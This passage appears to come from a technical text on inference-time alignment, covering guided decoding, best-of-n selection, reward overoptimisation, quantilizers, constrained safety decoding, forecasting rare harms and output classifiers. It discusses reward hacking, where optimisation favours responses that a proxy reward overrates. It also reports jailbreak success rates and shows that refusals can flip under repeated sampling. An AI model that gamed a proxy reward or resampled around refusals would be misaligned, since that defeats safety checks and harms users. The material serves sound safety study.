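This rule has the same form as the exact rule for safe responses, with the average of exp(r/β) in place of the chance of a safe ending. The second V is the same for all candidate tokens, so the decoder only has to add V(y₁…yₜ)/β to each token's logit and apply the softmax. In their simplified setting, Balasundaram and Rameshwar can compute the averages exactly by working backwards from the last token. A real language model has too many possible endings for this, so the decoder has to estimate the averages.

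The average reward of the possible endings differs from the quantity that the exact rule uses, so using it as an estimate can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose A and D in the drain example share one opening, and B and C share another, so that each opening has a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 4.82 after the first opening and 4.59 after the second. The exact rule therefore hardly changes the openings' probabilities, and D gets its correct probability of 0.427. The average rewards, however, are 0.6 and 1.4, so a decoder that used them would choose the first opening only 31% of the time and give D a probability of 0.26.

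Scoring openings by average reward underrates those that lead to either a very high or a very low reward. The error happens to help here because the high reward belongs to a dangerous answer. If D were an excellent answer that the model rarely produces, the same error would cause decoding to miss it.

Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) trains a value model to predict the final reward from each partial response. Such training usually minimises squared error, for which the best prediction is the average reward. Like FUDGE's classifier, the value model is less accurate if its training responses don't come from the model being steered.

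*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) avoids training a value model. At each step, the decoder takes the k most probable tokens, appends each one to the text and scores the result with an ordinary reward model. It adds this reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the language model's score for the token. The greedy version picks the token with the highest total, and another version samples instead. Since the reward model was trained on complete responses, its score for an unfinished one may be a poor predictor of how the response will turn out.

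The greedy version, tested on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with k = 10 and w = 1.5, raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, but the same reward model both guided the decoder and scored the results. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts, and the guided response won or tied in 64.33% of cases. As w increased, the average reward rose at first and then fell, and the text drifted away from the prompt. Maximising the reward of each fragment can therefore lower the reward of the finished response.

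Scoring ten candidates at every step of a 128-token response takes 1,280 evaluations by the reward model. Best-of-10 needs only ten evaluations, but it generates 1,280 tokens instead of 128. If the language model and the reward model are the same size and both reuse earlier computation, the two methods need similar amounts of compute.

A later comparison shows how much the results depend on the estimate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, steered every token of two small base models. They used a separate reward model to score the responses to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, where higher scores are better.

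| Model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, usual training | Value model, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

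ARGS and Transfer Q*, which looks several tokens ahead before scoring, improved responses to harmful requests but made responses to other requests worse than they were without guidance. Both value models improved responses to both kinds of request. The reward model used to score the results belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may share some errors.

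The new training method requires only that a value model's predictions over a response average to the final reward, so the individual predictions are partly undetermined. For example, raising every prediction for the first token by 1 and lowering every prediction for the second token by 1 would fit responses of the same length equally well. The predictions may be more useful for choosing tokens, but they are no longer estimates of V.

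Hu and colleagues then applied the guidance only where the entropy of the next-token distribution was high. For nearly all models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens, and steering the rest either did not help or made the text worse. If the values were exact, leaving out any correction would move the output away from the tilted distribution, so the benefit of steering fewer tokens suggests that the value models' errors outweigh their information at many tokens.

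In most of these tests, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Best-of-8 used the value model to choose its response, so it might have done better with a better judge of complete responses. Combining the two methods, by drawing several guided responses and keeping the best one, needed three to six times fewer passes through the network than ordinary best-of-n of the same quality.

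### When more samples make the answer worse

So far, success has meant a high reward, but a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose D's true value is −3, although the reward model still gives it 3. Suppose also that D's probability falls to 1%, and that A, B and C have probabilities of 44%, 33% and 22%.

| n | Probability of D | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
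| 1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 7% | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.13 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.47 | −0.37 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.92 | −2.62 |

The first few samples help because they replace A and B with C. After n = 7, further samples add little to this gain and mostly increase the chance of finding D. The reward keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at the reward would miss the decline.

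Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and later papers adopted their terms "proxy" for the learned reward and "gold" for the ideal one. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found the same effect with newer models. They sampled up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and used several reward models to choose among them. Since these questions have known answers, the true value is accuracy. With best-of-n, accuracy typically rose at first, then fell as n increased, even though the reward of the chosen answers kept rising.

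### A more cautious way to select

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cautious selection rule called inference-time pessimism, because a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent this kind of failure. In the example with a rare D, always returning D has a KL divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6. The χ² divergence, calculated by averaging π/πref under the new policy and subtracting 1, is 99. A χ² penalty therefore penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare response much more heavily.

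A bound used by Hsu and colleagues shows why this matters. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most

ε × √(1 + χ²)

The reward model here is wrong only about D, by 6 points, so ε = √(0.01 × 36) = 0.6. For a policy that always returns D, the bound is 0.6 × √100 = 6, which equals the error. A reward model can therefore seem accurate on ordinary responses but be badly wrong about the ones that optimisation selects.

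In Hsu and colleagues' form, maximising reward with a χ² penalty gives weights that grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the cautious rule approaches 41% B, 55% C and 4% D as the number of samples grows. The average true value is then 1.40, slightly below the peak of 1.50 for best-of-7, but it doesn't collapse when the developer draws too many samples. Exponential weights with β = 0.25 would give D a probability of 71%.

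In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, the cautious rule avoided the decline at large n, but it also stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough to make further search worthwhile.

Their own method, Best-of-Tails, chooses a rule between the two for each prompt, based on how the highest rewards are spread. If many candidates score near the maximum reward of 1, it moves towards the cautious rule, because small errors then decide which one wins. If high scores are rare, it moves towards exponential weights, which are better at picking out the exceptional response.

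The method uses the Hill estimator to measure how crowded the top rewards are. It averages log((1 − s)/(1 − r)) over the K highest rewards, where r is each candidate's reward and s is the next reward below the top K. With K = 2, a prompt whose top three rewards are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80 has an estimate of 1.50, while one with 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 has an estimate of 0.03. With the setting used in one test of the method, the weighting rule is 94% of the way from exponential to cautious for the first prompt and 23% of the way for the second.

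Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule and avoided the decline of best-of-n. Its theoretical justification compares upper bounds on the loss rather than the losses, and the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. The spread of scores also doesn't show which responses the reward model overrates. If D is the only candidate with a very high score, the method would give that score more weight.

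### Stronger optimisation of the wrong target

The same danger affects reinforcement learning and guided decoding, because it comes from their shared target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive how much true value a policy loses when it is tilted towards a proxy instead of the true reward. The loss depends on exp(error/β), so the same error causes a larger loss when β is smaller. In the original drain example, with D's true value again at −3, the loss is 0.91 at β = 2, 1.87 at β = 1 and 3.58 at β = 0.5.

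Averaging several reward models can help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with k reward models the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, if the models' errors are independent and average to zero. The proof doesn't cover errors that all the models share. If every model learned from annotators who overlooked the toxic gas, the average would overrate D just as much as each model does.

Even with a correct reward, the tilted distribution may not be what users want. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. Optimising for these values at β = 1 still produces the left-leaning response 77% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. Replacing the rewards with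 0 and 3 lowers that share to 31% and raises the average value to the user to 1.69.

They prove that, if rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum B, the best choice is to give B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold is the average value that the resulting policy achieves. In tests judged by GPT-4, responses from their method won or tied against the alternatives more than 66% of the time on average.

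The drain example shows the risk. If D's reward is correctly −3, the rewards span 5 points. A threshold reward with the same span, at β = 1, gives C 5 points and the other answers 0. This raises the average true value from 1.39 to 1.95, but it also nearly doubles D's probability, from 0.18% to 0.33%, because dangerous and unhelpful answers now get the same reward. With the faulty rewards, which span 3 points, only D is above the threshold, and its probability rises from 43% to 69%.

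### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) analyses how a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Whether the penalty fails this way depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose the reward model gives some worthless strings a reward of at least a million, and the reference model produces one of them with probability one in a trillion. A new policy returns such a string once in every thousand responses and otherwise matches the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.02. At any ordinary value of β, the objective strongly favours this policy, although none of its responses are better than before and one in a thousand is worthless.

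If large errors became rare exponentially, a reward of a million would have a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The same change of policy would then have a KL divergence of about 1,000, enough to cancel the gain at β = 1. With heavy tails, by contrast, the average of exp(r/β) can be infinite, in which case the tilted distribution doesn't exist. (Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" in a different sense, for rewards that crowd near a fixed maximum.)

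Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so an error affects the choice only if it changes that order. If errors are much larger than real differences in quality, the candidate whose reward is most overestimated wins. If the errors are also unrelated to quality, the winner is no better on average than a random response, however many samples the system draws.

Limiting the range of the reward removes the infinite values. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, tilting can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(B/β). With B = 3, this factor is 20 at β = 1 but about 10¹³ at β = 0.1, so the limit provides little protection when the KL penalty is weak.

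### Limiting the maximisation itself

Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the responses by reward, takes the top fraction q of the reference model's probability, and draws at random from within it. No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. For any harm c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

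average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the reference model

The bound holds however wrong the reward is, and nobody has to define the harm in advance or recognise it in a response. In the original drain example, D had the highest reward and a probability of 10%. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 returns D 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, so D becomes 1/q = 4 times as likely, which is the most the bound allows.

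Best-of-n has the same kind of bound, with n in place of 1/q. The returned response is one of the n candidates, so its expected harm can't exceed their total expected harm. With n = 4, D's probability is 0.344, below the limit of 0.4.

Every additional sample weakens the bound in best-of-n, but not in a quantilizer that keeps q fixed. A quantilizer that draws 1,000 responses and chooses at random among the 250 with the highest rewards has a factor of 4. The factor is still 4 if it draws 10,000 and chooses among the top 2,500. In the example with D at 1%, an ideal quantilizer with q = 1/4 returns C 88% of the time, B 8% and D 4%. Its average true value is 1.72, higher than best-of-n achieves with any number of samples.

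Guided decoding has no such bound when the value estimates are imperfect, because errors at successive tokens can multiply. If they double the probability of the chosen token at each of 20 steps, the whole response becomes about a million times as likely.

An upper bound that is a multiple of the base rate is reassuring only if the base rate is low. If the reference model responds harmfully to one in a million ordinary requests, best-of-16 does so for at most 16 in a million. If an attacker finds a prompt that the model answers harmfully 10% of the time, the same bound is 160%, so it provides no guarantee.

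## What can be promised about safety when outputs are sampled?

Suppose a model's most probable response to every query is safe, but plain sampling gives a harmful response to one query in a million on average. A decoder that always returned the most probable response would never give a harmful one. Over 100 million queries, sampling would give about 100 harmful responses, and the chance of giving none would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A developer who had checked only the most probable responses would have missed all the harmful ones.

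Testing sampled outputs can help bound the rate of harmful responses, but showing that the rate is very low takes many tests. If the true rate of harm is p, then m independent tests are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. After 10,000 safe tests, the rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 harmful responses in 100 million queries. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure.

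### Three kinds of constraint

A developer can also build a safety requirement into the objective. Let c(x,y) be a cost that measures how harmful a response is. The requirement can take three forms.

| Constraint on | Requirement | Harmful responses it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[c] ≤ τ | Any number, if other responses have low enough costs |
| Probability of harm | P(y is outside S(x)) ≤ ε | A share of up to ε |
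| Every output | Probability 0 for every y outside S(x) | None |

The first two are the same if the cost is 1 for every harmful response and 0 for every safe one. If costs vary but are never negative, Markov's inequality shows that an average cost of at most τ limits the probability of a cost of at least t to τ/t. With an average cost of at most 0.05, for example, at most 5% of responses can have a cost of 1 or more. This bound can fail if costs can be negative, because very safe responses can then offset harmful ones in the average.

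The average is usually taken over prompts as well as sampled responses. A model that always answers 95 of 100 prompts safely and the other five harmfully meets a 5% limit, but anyone who sends one of those five always gets a harmful response.

### The price of a harmful response

To limit the average cost, we maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖πref) subject to E[c] ≤ τ. The standard method puts a price λ on each unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

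E[r − λc] − β KL(π‖πref) + λτ

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. For a fixed λ, this is therefore the usual KL-regularised objective with r − λc as the reward, and its solution is

π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β)

If some policy keeps the average cost strictly below τ, a suitable λ makes this the solution of the constrained problem as well.

In the drain example, let D, the answer that produces toxic gas, have a cost of 1 and the others a cost of 0. With the original faulty rewards and β = 1, the unnormalised weights of A, B and C add up to 2.693, and D's weight is 2.009. The price multiplies D's weight by e^(−λ). To cap D at 5%, we solve

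2.009 e^(−λ) / (2.693 + 2.009 e^(−λ)) = 0.05

which gives e^(−λ) = 0.0706 and λ = 2.65. D's reward of 3 shrinks to an effective 0.35, below that of B.

| Limit on D | λ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (D at 42.7%) | 0 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 2.08 |
| 5% | 2.65 | 0.141 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 1.48 |
| 1% | 4.30 | 0.147 | 0.300 | 0.543 | 1.42 |
| One in a million | 13.52 | 0.149 | 0.303 | 0.549 | 1.40 |

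When the limit is small, reducing it tenfold adds about 2.3β to the penalty. D's probability is zero only if the penalty is infinite, in which case the solution is the tilted distribution conditioned on safety.

The right λ is easy to find in this example because a higher λ always lowers the average cost. At λ = 2, D's probability is 9.2%, which is too high, and at λ = 3 it is 3.6%, which is lower than necessary. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to λ = 2.65. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works in general. As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative.

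### Three ways to limit the average

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied this approach to language models in a method called Safe RLHF. During reinforcement learning, it raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the model meets the limit. They compared this with seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Very high or low values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and moderate values still did worse than adjusting λ during training.

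Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training, which is still about one response in 41. Many of these prompts were designed to provoke harm, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. The method also depends on a learned cost model. The one Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or unsafe, and a low average cost limits real harm only to the extent that the model's scores are right. Their plots of reward and cost used greedy decoding, so the plots don't show what sampling from the same models would produce.

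Wachi and colleagues reach the same solution in two steps. Since

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(−λc/β)

a developer can train for reward first and then treat the result as the reference model for safety training, with β/λ in place of β. In the drain example, the first step gives D a probability of 42.7%, and the second multiplies its weight by 0.0706 and brings it down to 5%. Each step can use DPO or a similar method with its own dataset. In theory the order makes no difference. In their experiments the results were mostly comparable in either order, but not at every setting.

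The proof bounds how far the trained policy can exceed the allowed level of harm. It assumes that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of features the model already computes, and that the policy passes a check with the learned safety score. The bound includes a factor of exp(2 × error/β), where the error combines mistakes in the reward, the safety score and λ. An error of 0.5 gives a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which makes the bound almost useless.

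LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. It draws several responses to each of a small set of prompts, uses them to estimate λ, and passes r − λc to an existing method such as best-of-n. The theory assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded. The estimate is reliable only if the prompts resemble those users will send. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as exact for methods that choose among whole responses and as a heuristic for methods that guide single tokens.

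Even for whole responses, this exactness holds only for the tilted distribution, which ordinary best-of-n approximates. In the drain example with λ = 2.65, D ranks above A but below B and C. Best-of-2 then returns D with probability 0.5² − 0.4² = 9%, which exceeds the 5% limit, while best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.5⁴ − 0.4⁴ = 3.7%, which is within the limit. A developer therefore has to check the limit again for the number of candidates in use. In the experiments with best-of-n, the estimated λ satisfied the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

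Chittepu and colleagues cite two later variants that go beyond limiting the average cost. One requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### A limit on every response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method designed to keep every response within a safety limit with probability 1. It gives each response a safety budget and subtracts a cost for each token. A response that exceeds its budget receives an infinite penalty. A policy with a finite average penalty must therefore have zero probability of exceeding the budget, because any positive probability of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite.

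The theorem assumes that costs are never negative, so a response can't regain budget it has spent. It also assumes that an optimal policy with a finite average penalty exists. Most importantly, it takes the cost function as given. If the function assigns no cost to the instructions that produce toxic gas, a response containing them stays within budget and counts as safe.

The working system replaces the theorem's infinite penalty with a large number, and it searches a limited set of sampled continuations, guided by a learned predictor, instead of finding the optimal policy. With a penalty of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the budget adds only 0.001 to the expected penalty, which a slightly better answer could outweigh.

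InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, the final model from Safe RLHF. A cost model made this judgement without human labels. Even if all 3,400 test examples in the dataset produced safe responses, the true failure rate for similar prompts could be almost 0.09%, or 88,000 in 100 million.

### A floor under the chance of a safe ending

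Value-filtered decoding, from *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), constrains the probability of harm. The exact next-token rule multiplies each token's probability by s, the chance of a safe ending after that token. Value-filtered decoding instead removes every token for which s is below a threshold and rescales the rest, keeping their proportions. In the earlier example with safe-ending chances of 0.1 and 0.9, conditioning still picks the riskier token 10% of the time, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 never does.

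Einbinder and colleagues prove that, from any point the filtered decoder can reach, the probability that the response ends safely is at least the threshold. The proof assumes that the decoder uses the true value of s and that at least one token is permitted at each step. The guarantee is weak for large deployments, because a threshold of 0.9 still allows harm in 10% of responses. A limit of one in a million would need a threshold of 0.999999, and tiny errors in s would then determine which tokens remain.

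Their second result limits unnecessary interference. If a prompt leads to a safe response with probability p under plain sampling, then among the responses that would have been safe, the share that the filter disturbs is at most

(threshold / (1 − threshold)) × ((1 − p)/p)

For p = 0.99, this is about 1% with a threshold of 0.5 and about 9% with a threshold of 0.9. The filter therefore keeps most safe answers when the model is already fairly safe.

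In practice, the system estimates s with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Adjusting the threshold on a separate set of safe responses restores the limit on unnecessary interference, but nothing restores the guaranteed floor. If every sampled candidate fails the test, the decoder uses the one with the highest estimate. On three datasets, the share of harmless responses rose from 76–86% to 92.5–93.5%. The language model that graded these responses had also labelled the classifier's training data, so the grader and the classifier may share some mistakes.

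### Forecasting rare responses

These guarantees leave a developer needing to know how often harm will occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability pᵢ that a single sampled response to query i shows some harmful behaviour. The chance of at least one such response in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe output, the chance of at least one unsafe output is 9.5% over 100,000 independent queries and 63% over a million. The overall risk can therefore be high even if no single query is especially risky.

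Jones and colleagues gave models questions with two possible answers and counted a model as choosing the harmful answer only if that answer's probability exceeded 0.5, which matches greedy decoding. A harmful answer with a probability of 0.4 doesn't count, although it would appear in 40% of samples.

One way to forecast the risk from the worst queries in a large deployment is to use a regular pattern in the highest probabilities of a harmful output. The logarithm of the highest probability expected among n queries shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose this probability is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000. A developer could therefore see only tiny probabilities in testing and still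 predict a substantial risk at scale.

Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings for this task, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

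Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead drew at least 100 responses to each query and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test and assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's responses violates that assumption.

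*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies outputs too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. It estimates how often small transformers rank a given token as the most probable when the inputs come from a known distribution. One method, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that lead to the rare output, then weights the results to correct for this. If the output normally appears once in a million inputs but once in ten under the altered distribution, each appearance gets a weight of about 10⁻⁵, and a few hundred draws give a usable estimate. Importance sampling outperformed a method that extrapolated from the model's logits, and both outperformed ordinary sampling. But it needs a formal description of the input distribution, which nobody has for real users' questions.

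### Refusals that change between samples

A refusal is sampled like any other response, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests led to a refusal in some runs and compliance in others.

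Testing each request once would miss much of the variation between sampled outputs. A model that refuses a request 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of refusing it in all of five independent tests. Repeated sampling or different decoding settings can raise the chance of harmful output even if the model does not change. A refusal rate therefore describes a model only for the decoding settings and number of samples per request used to measure it.

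The way safety training changes a model may make some of these failures worse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that, on harmful requests, the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of the response. Even a base model became much safer when its response began with the opening words of a refusal. Safety training had apparently taught the models how to begin a refusal but had changed their predictions for later tokens much less.

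Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 99.9% of samples, and 80% of its other openings lead to harm. Then 800 in a million samples lead to harm. If further training taught the model to stop before causing harm in nine out of ten of those cases, the rate would fall to 80 in a million, even though the probabilities of the first tokens would not change.

Qi and colleagues trained models for this kind of recovery by adding examples in which a response starts badly and then changes into a refusal, which made the models more robust to several kinds of attack. A later method, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), leaves the parameters unchanged. During generation, it reinserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which prompts the model to reassess the text so far and makes a late refusal more likely. Both methods raise the chance of a safe ending after a bad opening, but harm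 remains possible.

### Filtering after sampling

Developers therefore often add a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the response or both. An output classifier approximates the safe set S(x) and runs after the model has generated some or all of the text. It can block a response whatever probability the model gave it.

The risk also depends on what the system does after blocking a response. In the drain example after reinforcement learning at β = 1, D has a probability of 42.7%. Suppose the classifier detects D 95% of the time and never blocks a safe answer. If the system replaces each blocked response with a refusal, 2.1% of users receive D and 40.6% receive a refusal. If it draws new responses until one passes, nobody receives a refusal, but 3.6% of users receive D because each new draw may be a D that the classifier misses.

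When harmful responses are rare, most of a classifier's mistakes are on safe ones. If the earlier model, which produces 100 harmful responses in 100 million queries, is paired with a classifier that catches 95% of them but also blocks one safe response in a thousand, five harmful responses reach users and about 100,000 safe ones are blocked. Only about one blocked response in a thousand is harmful. A developer who wants to catch the last five must weigh that against the additional safe responses a stricter setting would block.

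Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers for both prompts and responses, trained on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

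Some classifiers check a response while the model is still writing it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, from Claude 4 onwards the service can stop partway through a response and report "refusal" as the reason. The user may already have received the beginning of the text, so the developer's program has to handle the partial response. Anthropic advises removing or rewriting the refused exchange before continuing the conversation.

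The system can also pass a blocked request to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it acknowledged that its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks sometimes flagged normal content. It let users continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, which it considered less capable of causing harm in these areas. A fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, but safety on the flagged requests then depends on the second model. In the example with 100 million queries, if a fallback model answered all 100,000 or so flagged requests and gave a harmful response to one in a thousand, it would add about 100 harmful responses to the five that the classifier missed. Coming from a weaker model, these might be less dangerous than the responses the classifier blocked.
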